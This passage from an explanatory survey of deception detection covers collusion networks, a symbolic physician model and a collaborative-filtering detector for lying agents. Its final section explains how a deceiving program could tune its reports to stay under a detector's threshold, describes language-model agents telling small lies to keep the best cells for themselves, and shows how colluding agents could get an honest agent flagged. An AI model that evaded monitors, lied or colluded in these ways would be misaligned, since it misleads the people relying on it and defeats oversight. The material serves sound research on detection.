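The products add up to 0.1732. Collusion accounts for 0.0900 of this, so its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.52. Guilt accounts for 0.0812, so its probability is 0.47. If collusion were impossible, the same two reports would have raised the probability of guilt to 0.98, so a one in ten chance that the inspectors are corrupt cuts that probability by about half.

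The result looks less strange if we compare how often honest and colluding pairs would produce each combination of reports.

| Reports | From an honest pair | From a colluding pair | Collusion afterwards | Guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "guilty" | 9.25% of the time | 90% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Both "innocent" | 81.25% | 10% | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| One of each | 9.5% | 0% | 0 | 0.10 |

Most suspects in this story are innocent, so an honest pair of inspectors rarely accuses anyone, whereas a pair that always lies usually does. Two accusations therefore raise the probability of collusion, and two reports of innocence lower it to about 0.013. If the inspectors disagree, they cannot be colluding, because two people who know the same truth and always lie about it must say the same thing. Their conflicting reports then cancel out, and the probability of guilt returns to its base rate.

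A lie that matches what the target already expects is hard to detect without other evidence. In this network, if the suspect is the hitman and the inspectors are protecting him, they will say "innocent", and the detector will rate them as more trustworthy than before.

Adding more inspectors would not help if they might all belong to the same conspiracy. A third "guilty" report from such an inspector slightly lowers the probability of guilt, to 0.46, and raises the probability of collusion to 0.54. Each further unanimous report makes collusion slightly more likely because honest inspectors sometimes make mistakes, while conspirators never disagree.

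### What an independent witness changes

In the full case, the police also hear from a forensic expert and an eyewitness, who have no link to the mob. The network has no arrow from "collusion" to their reports, so those reports provide evidence about the inspectors only through the suspect's guilt. Suppose one such witness is right 95% of the time, like an honest inspector.

| The inspectors | The independent witness | Collusion | Guilt |
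|---|---|---|---|
| Both "guilty" | "Guilty" | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Both "guilty" | "Innocent" | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Both "innocent" | "Innocent" | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Both "innocent" | "Guilty" | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If the witness confirms the accusation, guilt explains why the inspectors said "guilty", and the probability of collusion falls from 0.52 to 0.06. If the witness contradicts them, guilt becomes a poor explanation, and the probability of collusion rises to 0.93. A single outside report changes this probability far more than a third inspector's report could, because the suspected conspirators cannot have produced it.

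In the bottom row, two reports of innocence followed by one independent accusation leave the probability of collusion at 0.21, since the most likely explanation is still that the witness made a mistake about an innocent man. A detector that treated every contradiction as proof of lying would raise a false alarm in most of these cases.

### How people answered

Pilditch and colleagues gave the case to 180 people in the UK. The participants first repeated back the probabilities of guilt and collusion, and the researchers built a network for each person from those answers, so nobody was marked wrong for misremembering the base rates. Everyone then heard from the inspectors, the forensic expert and the eyewitness in turn. After each stage, they estimated both probabilities and said whether each had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

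Participants did badly when they had only the inspectors' reports. Among those who heard two reports of innocence, 10% correctly said that collusion had become less likely, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. This group's numerical estimates of collusion rose when they should have fallen. Among those who heard two accusations, 28% correctly said that collusion had become more likely, and the group's estimates rose too little.

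Pilditch and colleagues attribute this to base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge evidence without considering how common each possibility was beforehand. The network supports this explanation. If we ignore the base rate of guilt and treat it as 50-50, the probability of collusion is 0.11 after either two accusations or two reports of innocence. That is much too low in the first case and much too high in the second, and people's errors go in the same directions.

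When the inspectors disagreed, collusion was impossible whatever the base rates, but the 59 people who saw a disagreement put the probability of collusion at 25% on average and were no better than chance at saying that it had gone down. Base-rate neglect cannot explain this. Perhaps some took the disagreement as a sign that something was wrong. Others may not have accepted that a disagreement ruled out collusion. The instructions described the colluders as "motivated to always lie", and a participant could reasonably think that clever conspirators would stage a disagreement to look independent.

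People did much better once independent witnesses appeared. In each group whose inspectors had agreed, between 56% and 77% of people correctly said which way the probability of collusion had moved after the forensic expert's report, and between 68% and 90% did so for guilt. So most people understood explaining away in this setting, even though their numerical estimates were often wrong. They still overestimated collusion when the inspectors had said "innocent" and underestimated it when the inspectors had said "guilty". Pilditch and colleagues recommend that investigators be cautious about any estimate of deception made before independent evidence arrives.

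A program would not make these arithmetical mistakes, but it would depend just as much on the numbers that its designer supplied.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows what happens to the verdict on two accusations when we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Collusion | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Base rate of collusion is 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
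| Base rate of collusion is 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Colluders investigate separately and are each right 95% of the time | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Colluders agree to tell the truth half the time | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Colluders always say "innocent" | 0 | 0.98 |

A detector's conclusion depends heavily on the base rate of collusion, which is the number it is least likely to know. A buyer can look up how many used cars have been in accidents, but not easily how many sellers lie, because successful lies leave no record. If a detector assigns equal probability to rates of 0.01 and 0.30, it can average the two, which gives a posterior probability of collusion of 0.64. That is correct for a single case, but it hides how much the answer depends on the rate, since a rate of 0.01 gives 0.09 and a rate of 0.30 gives 0.81.

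The argument about disagreement depends on the colluders having perfect knowledge, even though dropping that assumption hardly changes the verdict on two accusations. If the colluders investigate separately and are each wrong 5% of the time, they contradict each other exactly as often as honest inspectors do, so a disagreement leaves the probability of collusion at 0.10. A detector that cleared any two agents as soon as they disagreed would therefore depend on liars never making mistakes.

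The assumption of constant lying is the least realistic. Pilditch and colleagues chose it to keep the example simple, and they note that colluders might sometimes tell the truth to keep the deception going. People do this in experiments. In Ettinger and Jehiel's *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2016), participants played a twenty-round game in which one round counted for more than the rest. Senders who gained from misleading the receiver often told the truth until that round and then lied, and they did so much more often than standard game theory predicts. In a network that assumes constant lying, every honest round would have counted as proof that the sender was not a deceiver.

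The last row of the table shows that a change in the colluders' goals can reverse what the detector concludes about the inspectors from the same testimony. If colluders want only to keep the hitman out of prison and have no interest in framing anyone, they say "innocent" whoever the suspect is. Two accusations then clear the inspectors and raise the probability that the suspect is guilty to 0.98.

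*Deception by Design* (2015), a paper on defending computer networks, replaces the fixed table with a strategy. The sender sees the truth and chooses a message, and the receiver then gets a second signal that may give evidence of deception. The probability of this signal depends on the truth and the message, so the model can include false alarms and missed lies. Both sides know how accurate the detector is, so the sender can take this into account when deciding whether to lie.

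The table for the used-car seller differs from the inspectors' table because a dishonest seller has no reason to claim that an undamaged car crashed. Suppose that 10% of cars have crashed and 10% of sellers are dishonest. Dishonest sellers always say "No accidents", and honest ones are right 95% of the time. When the buyer hears "No accidents", the probability of a crash falls from 0.10 to 0.017, and the probability that the seller is dishonest rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. If a registry then shows that the car did crash, the probability that the seller is dishonest rises to 0.69. A buyer that called every false answer a lie would wrongly accuse the other 31% of these sellers, who made an honest error.

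Even then, the dishonest seller might have been bullshitting, because liars and bullshitters have the same column in this table. To tell them apart, the network needs another node for what the seller believes, and the buyer needs some evidence about it.

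## Detecting a lie from contradictions and motives

A detector cannot observe what a speaker believes, but it can check whether the speaker's statements contradict each other and consider what the speaker would gain from being believed. Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, combine these two clues in a symbolic design for an agent that can start to distrust a speaker partway through a conversation. Their main example is a hospital physician talking to a patient who may be lying.

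### Separate stores for each agent

The physician has separate stores for her beliefs, goals and intentions. When she talks to a patient, she creates three more for him and links them to her own beliefs, since they contain what she believes about him. Each entry has labels, including one for its source, much like beliefs in Jason.

By default, the physician's model of the patient inherits her own beliefs. Suppose she believes that he is sick and has a cold, while he thinks that he has flu. Her model needs only two entries, "I have flu" and "I do not have a cold". The second stops the model from inheriting her belief that he has a cold. It does inherit her belief that he is sick, so she doesn't need to store that again. The model also inherits all her inference rules, so she can work out what he would conclude by reasoning within it.

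Bridewell and Isaac chose this design because possible worlds seemed impractical for a program that has to keep up with a conversation. A possible-worlds model starts with every possibility and eliminates some, whereas the physician adds an entry only when she has a reason to from the conversation. She can also hold two contradictory beliefs for a while, which axiom D forbids but the detection method depends on.

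With only these two sets of stores, she can represent a patient who is mistaken. To represent a liar, she needs a further layer for what the patient wants her to believe. If he complains of a headache, she can store

`(B Patient (G (B Physician (has-headache Patient))))`

Here B stands for beliefs and G for goals. The entry means that the patient's goal is to make the physician believe that he has a headache. She can store this without believing that he has one.

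### Three physicians and one patient

A patient tells his physician that he has a terrible headache. When the physician suggests Tylenol, the patient says that he is allergic to it and that Vicodin really helped last time. Vicodin combines hydrocodone, an addictive narcotic, with acetaminophen (paracetamol), the active ingredient in Tylenol, so a patient who is allergic to Tylenol should not be able to take Vicodin either.

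A naive physician stores each of the patient's statements as a fact and forms the intention to give him Vicodin. She then infers that he is allergic to Vicodin, which conflicts with her belief that it works for him. She could offer ibuprofen as a safer option, but she cannot consider that he might be lying because she has no model of him.

A sceptical physician, perhaps warned by a nurse that the patient is a known addict, puts every statement in the third layer. She then works out what he wants her to do by reasoning as a physician who believed him and wanted to treat him. That physician would prescribe Vicodin, so she can see what his statements would achieve before she accepts any of them. But she would treat an honest patient with the same suspicion.

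The third physician starts out naive and becomes sceptical:

1. She accepts the patient's statements and intends to give him Vicodin.
2. She infers that he is allergic to Vicodin and notices the contradiction.
3. She looks for an ulterior motive and finds one, since Vicodin can also be used to get high.
4. She creates the extra layers and moves everything that rests on the patient's word into the third one, including her intention to prescribe Vicodin.
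5. She adds the goal of intoxication to her model of him.
6. She removes "allergic to Vicodin" from the third layer, because it conflicts with what he said.
7. She concludes that he is seeking drugs and decides to recommend a rehabilitation clinic.

Her stores now look like this:

| Layer | Beliefs | Goals | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | The patient is seeking drugs | Treat the patient | Recommend rehabilitation |
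| Her model of the patient | Inherited from her | Get intoxicated | None |
| What the patient wants her to think | He has a headache, is allergic to Tylenol and does well on Vicodin | Inherited from her | Give him Vicodin |

The source labels make step 4 possible. She keeps her goal of treating the patient because it comes from her job, not from anything he said. The headache is part of his story, so she stops believing in it along with the rest, although an addict can have a headache too.

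According to truth-default theory in psychology, people believe what they hear until something in the context makes them suspicious. The third physician behaves in much the same way. Sarkadi (2024) recommends the theory to designers in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*.

### What triggers the switch

The physician becomes suspicious only when she finds both a contradiction and a possible motive. If a motive were enough, she would suspect everyone who asked for a strong painkiller. A contradiction alone isn't enough either, since she could respond by dropping one of the conflicting beliefs or changing the prescription. Bridewell and Isaac use the motive to choose between these responses.

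She finds the motive by abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. She knows that people who want to get high ask for narcotics, and this patient has asked for one, so perhaps he wants to get high. She may be wrong, because other goals would explain the same request. Under Bridewell and Isaac's rule, a speaker may have an ulterior motive if several unrelated goals could explain what they say. A request for Vicodin meets this condition because Vicodin, unlike Tylenol, intoxicates as well as relieving pain.

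They test the rule on a second patient, who claims to be allergic to Advil and asks for Motrin. Both are brands of ibuprofen, so the contradiction is the same, but ibuprofen has no recreational use. The physician finds no ulterior motive and can infer that the patient has misremembered a reaction or confused the names.

This comparison also exposes a weakness, because the two cases differ only in the drugs. Suppose the first patient once got a rash after taking Tylenol, wrongly blamed the drug, and has since taken Vicodin without knowing what it contains. Everything he says is sincere, but the physician finds the same contradiction and motive and sends him to a rehabilitation clinic. Wanting stronger relief for his headache would also explain his request, but the design has no probabilities for comparing that explanation with addiction.

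Default inheritance makes this false alarm more likely. The physician knows that the two drugs share an ingredient, so her model of the patient includes that knowledge unless she has a reason to think otherwise. But the contradiction suggests that he doesn't know, since a drug seeker who understood what Vicodin contains would claim an allergy to something else.

For the same reason, a well-informed liar escapes detection. If the patient says that he is allergic to ibuprofen and that Tylenol is too weak for headaches like this one, his statements are consistent and Vicodin is a sensible next step. He has the same motive as before, but without a contradiction, the physician has no reason to look for it.

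Bridewell and Isaac describe another way that ignorance can produce false statements. A patient might say he is allergic to ibuprofen because he doesn't know what it is and is embarrassed to ask. This is bullshit according to the formula of Sakama and colleagues, but the patient may care about the truth and not want to mislead anyone about his health. Bridewell and Isaac suggest that the physician cross-check such answers or ask more pointed questions, but they leave the details to future work.

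### When nobody knows the motive

In Bridewell and Isaac's harder case, a mother tells a physician that her daughter has constant headaches and sinus trouble. The girl has already seen three doctors and had two operations. The physician examines her and finds nothing wrong, but the mother insists that her daughter is ill and asks for an X-ray. The mother has been inventing the illness for years, a pattern doctors call Münchausen by proxy.

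Doctors easily miss such cases because few parents invent illnesses for their children and a false accusation does great harm. There is also no obvious motive, such as intoxication, to look for. Medical writers have suggested that these parents want attention or control, but the real reason is often unknown.

The physician therefore reasons in a different order than with the drug seeker, where suspicion of a lie led to the diagnosis. She keeps the beliefs that her examination supports and moves the mother's claims, along with the intention to order an X-ray, into the layer for what the mother wants her to think. She is not yet accusing the mother of lying, since two honest people can disagree. She then notes that the child is healthy but the mother insists otherwise and wants an X-ray, and infers that the mother's goal is an unnecessary test. From that goal she infers Münchausen by proxy,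 and from that diagnosis she concludes that the mother has been lying. The mother's underlying motive remains unknown, and the model represents it with a pair of question marks.

The weak step is the inference that the test is unnecessary. In the physician's model, the mother's belief store is empty, so by default she inherits the belief that her daughter is healthy. A mother who believed that would know the X-ray was pointless, but an anxious and honest mother would say exactly the same things. To represent the honest mother, the physician would have to add the entry "my daughter is ill". The accusation depends on whether the physician adds this entry, and Bridewell and Isaac do not explain how to decide.

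### Motives that outrank honesty

*Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) defines an ulterior motive more precisely. Every modelled agent has, by default, the goal of saying only what it believes, and an ulterior motive is any goal that the agent ranks above this one. The motive need not be secret, and the agent can pursue it without saying anything false. A patient who wants Vicodin to sell on the street has an ulterior motive even if he is also in severe pain.

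They then classify what a speaker may be doing when it contradicts the hearer. Suppose a buyer has seen a registry record of a crash, and the seller says "No accidents".

| What the buyer thinks the seller believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashed | Lie | Slip of the tongue |
| Nothing either way | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| The car never crashed | Half-truth ("paltering") | Honest error |

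To fill in the middle row, Isaac and Bridewell add a marker for ignorance, which blocks inheritance just as a contrary belief does. The first physician could have used it to record that her patient doesn't know what Vicodin contains.

Unlike the main definition of Sakama and colleagues, this scheme does not require a liar to intend the hearer to believe the lie. If a seller tells one buyer a falsehood meant for another buyer who is listening, the scheme still counts it as a lie because the seller ranks its goal above honesty.

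The bottom row is less convincing. It fits a half-truth like the seller's comment about the inspection, but it also covers a seller that wrongly believes the car never crashed, says so, and would have lied if necessary. This seller has an ulterior motive in their sense, but it believes what it says, so it has made an honest error.

The scheme also requires the buyer to know how the seller ranks its goals. Every seller wants to make a sale, but the sale is an ulterior motive only for a seller that ranks it above honesty. A buyer usually can't tell how a seller ranks the two from one conversation.

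Bridewell and Isaac, in *Reasoning About Deceit*, give an example in which a speaker's other behaviour helps explain a false statement. Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair says he is the best. Will then auditions for a talent show, and the judges laugh at his singing. Either Alistair cannot judge singing or he was being polite. If he otherwise has good taste in music, politeness is the better explanation. Bridewell and Isaac treat politeness as a standing norm of conversation, like honesty or brevity, and reserve "deception proper" for cases where some other goal takes priority over these norms. Under the definition used for software agents, however, Alistair did deceive Will.

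Their 2017 book chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues* applies these ideas to robots. In an interview about the chapter, Bridewell told Gizmodo that to recognise deception, a robot must represent the beliefs and goals of others, the standing norms, and the ulterior motives that can override them. He gave the example of a car salesperson who says that high mileage means a car will last a long time. She may be lying or she may believe it, and a buyer who knows her motives can judge only which is more likely.

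Isaac and Bridewell also outline a procedure for reaching a verdict:

1. Rule out the kinds of statement that are unlikely in this setting. A witness in court, for instance, probably isn't bullshitting.
2. Decide how precise the verdict has to be for the next action. An emergency physician may only need to know whether the patient is lying, while a family doctor also needs to know whether he is an addict or a dealer.
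3. Check for patterns that have their own rules. One is pandering, where a speaker says what it thinks the hearer wants it to believe.
4. Ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive.
5. Ask what the speaker believes about the claim.
6. If the verdict is still too vague, assume an answer to whichever of these two questions is open, and go back to step 3.

The first step saves a lot of work, but it can cause false alarms. Isaac and Bridewell suggest that in many settings a detector can ignore slips, ignorance and half-truths. Such a detector would classify every speaker who has no opinion on a claim as a bullshitter, including the patient who was too embarrassed to ask about ibuprofen.

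Bridewell and Isaac describe the procedure as far from a well-defined computational one. In 2011 they had called implementation the obvious next step, and expected the changing inheritance between stores to be the main difficulty. They hoped to use AbRA, an abductive reasoner presented in *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference* (Bridewell and Langley, 2011). The physician cases are therefore worked examples, and they report no error rates for them.

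### Comparing arguments and stories

A detector can also look for conflicts between the arguments a speaker uses in public and those it probably accepts in private. In abstract argumentation, a model consists of arguments and the attacks between them. As Kampik explains in the handbook by Castagna and colleagues, a set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack each other and together they attack every argument that attacks any of them.

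Suppose a seller argues that its price is fair because the car never crashed. The buyer attacks this argument by pointing to a repair invoice, and the seller attacks the buyer's argument by replying that the invoice belongs to another car. If only these three public arguments are considered, the seller's two survive. But the buyer thinks the seller has also noticed that the chassis number on the invoice matches this car. This fourth argument defeats the claim about another car, so the buyer's argument survives and defeats the seller's argument for its price.

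*Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019) turns this comparison into a test. The detector works out which arguments are acceptable given all the public announcements, and which are acceptable in its model of the speaker's private arguments. It then restricts both results so that it can compare them, and applies a criterion for deception or honesty. The test depends on how accurate the model of the speaker is. If the buyer assumes the seller knew the chassis number, but the seller never looked at it, the buyer will mistake the seller's honest error in arguing about another car for deception.

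Intelligence analysts face similar problems with much more evidence. Their best-known method for detecting deception is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help them choose between hypotheses. In the Vicodin case, the claimed allergy and the request for the drug fit both a drug seeker and a confused patient. A record of Vicodin prescriptions from three other hospitals that month would count heavily against mere confusion. However, as Sarkadi notes, analysts find the method tedious and mentally demanding.

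Sarkadi proposes to support analysts with a framework, DAMAS, which would simulate the agents in a case, including what each believes about the others. Analysts would use the simulations to generate rival stories and choose the one that best explains the evidence. He recommends choosing with a method by Bex, in which a story is a chain of causes and effects, and arguments link its parts to evidence. In one story about a car, the seller read the repair invoice and lied to protect the car's price. In another, the previous owner removed the invoice from the file before the seller saw it. A letter from the garage addressed to the seller would support the first story.

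This approach could catch some liars who never contradict themselves, because the evidence can count against a consistent story. It would still miss a lie if the story fits all the evidence the analysts have, or if nobody thinks of the true explanation. Sarkadi hopes that DAMAS could make the analysis unbiased, but warns that models built on a biased theory of deception would mislead analysts.

DAMAS is a proposal, in a paper that Sarkadi marked as work in progress, but researchers have built some of the pieces. Sarkadi cites a 2015 support tool for intelligence analysts by Toniolo and colleagues, and 2016 work by Cocarascu and Toni that extracts arguments from online reviews to find deceptive ones.

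In his chapter of the handbook by Castagna and colleagues, Sarkadi compares three models of deception that he helped to create. Two are the car dealers programmed in Jason. In the third, an interrogator questions a deceiver who is trying to tell a believable story, and each models the arguments the other knows. The third model is the only one that represents detection and the only one without an implementation.

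## Detecting a deceiver by comparing it with other agents

A buyer that asks several agents about the same cars can learn how their answers usually relate, and notice when one agent breaks the pattern. A physician who hears a false but consistent story can't make this comparison, having only the patient's word to examine. Eugene Santos, Gregory Johnson and Deqing Li developed the idea of comparing agents in a series of papers that began in 2004.

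Santos and Johnson (2004), in *Toward detecting deception in intelligent systems*, considered a decision maker who relies on many electronic sources, such as diagnostic programs. They borrowed collaborative filtering from recommender systems, where it finds users with similar tastes and uses their opinions to recommend items (Good, Schafer and colleagues, *Combining Collaborative Filtering with Personal Agents for Better Recommendations*). Santos and Johnson used it to predict each agent's answers, so that a detector could pick out unexpected ones.

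### Predicting one agent's answer

In this invented example, three inspection programs, A, B and C, estimate the percentage chance that a car has hidden damage. The buyer has their estimates for four earlier cars and wants to check A's estimate for a fifth.

| Program | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 | Average of cars 1–4 | Correlation with A | Car 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | – | 60 |
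| B | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 0.8 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 0.6 | 90 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if two programs' answers rise and fall together, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Li and Santos later used a predictor from GroupLens, a 1994 system for recommending online news articles. Its standard formula is

$$\text{prediction for A} = \bar{x}_A + \frac{\sum_u r_{Au}\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)}{\sum_u |r_{Au}|}$$

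where $\bar{x}_A$ is A's average past answer, $x_u$ is another program's answer about the new car, $\bar{x}_u$ is that program's own average, and $r_{Au}$ is its correlation with A. On car 5, B is 40 points above its average and C is 30 points above. The prediction for A is therefore 50 + (0.8 × 40 + 0.6 × 30) / 1.4, or about 86.

A answered 60, which is 26 points below the prediction. To judge whether this gap is large, the buyer applies the same formula to the four earlier cars. The errors for those cars are between 3 and 9 points, and their standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) is 6.4. The gap on car 5 is about four standard deviations, so a detector with a threshold of three would flag it. A real detector would need data on far more than four cars, but the calculation would be the same.

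A's answer of 60 would not look odd by itself, since it is above A's own average. A program that always estimates 20 points higher than everyone else would not be flagged for it, because each prediction starts from the program's own average, whereas a majority vote would treat the program as unreliable. Li and Santos argue for comparing agents this way because deception is a departure from what the speaker believes, and those beliefs may differ from both public opinion and the facts.

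### What an unexpected answer can mean

The gap shows only that A's answer is surprising. A may be lying to help the seller, but it may also have misread a sensor, or be the only program that had data from under the car. Santos and Johnson wanted to find accidental errors as well as deliberate ones, and they treated detecting a suspicious answer separately from classifying and correcting it.

Santos and Li (2010) tested the approach further in *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems*. They think the assumption that all agents are benevolent rarely holds in practice. In their experiments, they found the method effective and examined how different factors changed the detection rate. They also ran preliminary experiments on misinformation and on systems with more than one deceiver.

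They chose to study agents' reasoning because people who judge by behaviour spot liars only slightly better than chance on average, and training helps little. Wording is not a very reliable clue either, because a careful liar can control it and the question partly determines it. Anyone asked "Did you go to class today?" will begin with "Yes, I" or "No, I", whether or not they went.

In *Deception detection in human reasoning*, Li and Santos (2011) moved from finding inconsistencies to explaining the reasoning behind them, and proposed cues that might distinguish deception from truth. The following year, they tried to distinguish deception from honest error.

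### Reasoning backwards from a conclusion

In *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, Li and Santos (2012) start from the premise that an honest speaker reasons from evidence to a conclusion, while a deceiver first picks the conclusion that the target is supposed to accept and then works out what else would have to be true. For example, a seller that begins with "this car never crashed" will go on to say that the frame is straight and the price is fair.

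The seller's other beliefs have not changed, however, and they influence the parts of the story that it does not think to adjust. Li and Santos expect this to leave three signs:

- **Inconsistency.** Some statements differ from what this speaker would normally say, judging by its past answers and by the agents that usually agree with it.
- **Untruthfulness.** Some statements differ from what honest agents say when they reach the same conclusion.
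- **Service to the goal.** The statements that the speaker changed are the ones that support its conclusion.

An honest speaker can show one of these signs. Someone who has changed their mind is inconsistent with their past, but their new story should resemble those of other people who hold the new opinion. Someone with an original argument reasons differently from everyone else who reached the same conclusion, but in keeping with how they usually think. Random mistakes can produce both inconsistency and untruthfulness, so Li and Santos also look at how the two are related.

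One prediction is that a deceiver will work hardest at making the obviously important statements convincing and will overlook minor details, which then fail to fit the story. The statements it changed most from its real beliefs should therefore look the most truthful, and those it left unchanged should look the least truthful. An exception would be a deceiver that overdoes a detail honest speakers usually ignore. Random errors should not show this pattern.

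They also predict that when a deceiver alters one statement, closely related statements have to change with it, while less closely related ones are affected less. A listener who misses the original change would find the rest of the story coherent.

### A simulated false accusation

To test these ideas, Li and Santos simulated a false accusation from a court case in a Hong Kong television drama. The advantage of a scripted case over a real one is that its writers decide who is lying, and the script contains enough about the liar's reasoning to model it.

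One belief network of 16 statements about the case represents the accuser's beliefs, and another represents the beliefs of someone making the same accusation truthfully. The two networks have the same conditional probabilities and differ only in the base rates of two background facts, one of which is whether the accused was new to the club where the events began.

They generated the deceptive story by adding the accusation to the accuser's network as if it were an established fact, then using the network to calculate the other probabilities. They generated her honest story in the same way but left out the accusation. They converted probabilities above 0.66 to "true", low ones to "false", and those in between to "unknown".

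Turning probabilities into a story one statement at a time can produce an impossible story. Suppose exactly one of ten people will win a lottery, and each has a 10% chance. A program that judged each person separately would predict that nobody wins. Li and Santos therefore first find the most probable complete situation, in which one person wins. They then calculate the probability of each statement with all the others fixed as they are in that situation.

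Thirteen of the 16 statements in the resulting deceptive story matched what the accuser claims in the drama, and all 16 in the honest story matched the truth.

The detector also needs other agents for comparison. Li and Santos made 19 by slightly altering the accuser's network and ten by altering the truthful accuser's network, so the simulation had 29 truthful agents and one deceiver. They ran every network 100 times with different evidence, and no agent lied in these training runs. To check for inconsistency, the detector predicts each statement from agents whose answers correlate with the accuser's. To check for untruthfulness, it compares the story with those of truthful agents that reached the same conclusion. Li and Santos also created stories containing honest errors by adding random errors to what an agent had inferred.

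### Results of the simulation

The evidence fixed four of the 16 statements, which left 12 for the detector to score. The accuser had changed nine of those 12. The scores below are in standard deviations.

| Statement | Inconsistency | Untruthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The nine that the accuser changed | 2.93 to 4.63 | 0 to 0.95 |
| The accused was new to the club (unchanged) | 0 | 1.59 |
| The accused refused to pay (unchanged) | 0.48 | 1.44 |
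| The accused knew her address (unchanged) | 0.04 | 0 |

With a threshold of three standard deviations, the detector found eight of the nine changed statements and flagged none of the unchanged ones. The ninth scored 2.93. The scores separated the two groups completely, since any threshold between 0.5 and 2.9 would have found all nine without a false alarm.

The changes also spread roughly as predicted. The accuser changed statements near the centre of the network but left some at its edges alone, including the fact that the accused was new to the club. In her story he got drugs there, which only a regular could easily have done. A truthful accuser would have described him as a regular, so his being new is the kind of detail that Li and Santos expected a deceiver to overlook.

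The other results compare the deceptive story with the stories that contained random errors.

| Measure | Deceptive story | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between inconsistency and untruthfulness | −0.52 | 0.31 to 0.98 |
| Inconsistent statements that serve the goal | 6 of 7 | About 0 of 3 |

For the second measure, Li and Santos used the training runs to predict each inconsistent statement from the conclusion and the evidence. They counted a statement as serving the goal if it matched the prediction.

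### How much the two comparisons show

The correlation of −0.52 is based on 12 statements in one story. If the two signs were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 8% of the time. The result also depends almost entirely on two details that the accuser overlooked, the club and the payment. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.35, within the range for random errors. A slightly more careful liar, who remembered to call the accused a regular and dropped the claim about payment, would probably have passed this test.

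The way Li and Santos built the simulation almost guarantees the result for service to the goal. They produced the lie by fixing the conclusion and letting the network fill in the rest, and the test checks whether the statements are what one would expect given that conclusion. Random errors fail the test because they are not connected to any conclusion.

A more serious problem is that honest errors are rarely random. If the seller's records wrongly show that a car never crashed, it will also infer that the frame is straight and the price is fair. Sellers with accurate records would disagree, so all three statements would look inconsistent. The statements are also closely related and all support the sale. If the seller truthfully mentions a repainted door, that would look like a detail a liar had overlooked. This honest seller therefore closely matches the signs of deception that Li and Santos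 propose.

Li and Santos note that reasoning from an assumption can be identical to reasoning from a sincere belief. They rely on the deceiver's other beliefs to reveal the difference, but a person with one important mistaken belief also has other beliefs that do not fit it. Their simulation shows that the method can distinguish a coherent false story from scattered mistakes, but it did not test whether the method can distinguish a lie from a coherent mistake, which is usually what a buyer needs to know.

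A sincere change of mind is also hard to rule out. Li and Santos expect someone who has changed their mind to be inconsistent but not untruthful. Yet their deceiver was barely untruthful either, with no statement reaching two standard deviations. They attribute this to how similar they had made the two accusers' networks, which they had expected to make untruthfulness hard to detect. A detector would have flagged this accuser because of her inconsistency, and it would also flag anyone who had recently been persuaded of something important.

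### How much the detector needs to know

The simulation strongly favoured the detector. Nineteen of the 29 other agents were near copies of the deceiver, so its honest answers were easy to predict. A buyer in a real market is unlikely to find even one seller that resembles another so closely.

The detector also had 100 earlier answers from each agent, all of them honest. If an agent has understated damage by 15 points from the start, its average already includes the lie, and every new understatement will match the prediction. The method detects changes in behaviour, so it can catch an honest agent that starts lying but not one that has always lied in the same way.

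The result also does not show how often the method would accuse honest agents, because it counts statements within a single deceptive story. As a rough illustration, suppose that prediction errors follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. An honest answer would fall more than three standard deviations from its prediction about once in 370 cases. A detector that checked 12 statements per story would flag about 3% of honest stories. If 1% of stories were deceptive and the detector caught every one, about three-quarters of the stories it flagged would be honest.

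Li and Santos later applied the approach to data from people. Bonette (2019) reports in *Dartmouth Engineers Develop New Way to Know Liars' Intent* that they used a survey of 100 people's opinions on controversial topics, along with 800 real and 400 fictitious reviews of the same 20 hotels. This is a much better test than a television plot. Santos said that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the only algorithm that both detects deception and distinguishes it from benign acts. Bonette adds that the method was still limited by how much data it needed on each speaker's past arguments.

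Extracting the arguments from a story automatically was another obstacle, which Santos described as an open challenge in The Dartmouth's *Thayer researchers develop method of detecting lies* (2019). Language models have since made this much easier, but they do not provide a record of what a particular seller said when it was honest.

### Deceivers that know the method

In the same article, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan warned that deceivers adapt once they learn what a detector looks for. Li and Santos argue that adapting is difficult because a deceiver would have to consider what the listener believes about its intentions, which people find mentally demanding. This argument is weaker for software. In the inspection example, if program A had B's and C's answers, it could calculate its own predicted answer of 86 and report 67, just under three standard deviations lower. The buyer would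 then underestimate the damage and get no warning.

Language-model agents already make small distortions of this sort. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a game in which one agent could see the value of every cell on a map, and another had to choose cells based on the first one's report. The informed agent often lied to keep the best cells for itself. Most of its lies changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2, which was enough to alter the other agent's choice but small enough to be believable.

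Deceivers can do more harm by working together. Suppose that car 5 really is damaged, but B and C have agreed to protect the seller, so each reports its own average, 40 for B and 60 for C. The formula then predicts 50 for A. When A honestly answers 85, its answer is more than five standard deviations from the prediction. B is only 2.5 standard deviations from its prediction and C only 1.75, so a detector with a threshold of three would flag only A, the one honest program. Recommender systems face a version of this attack, in which sellers create fake users to promote a product.

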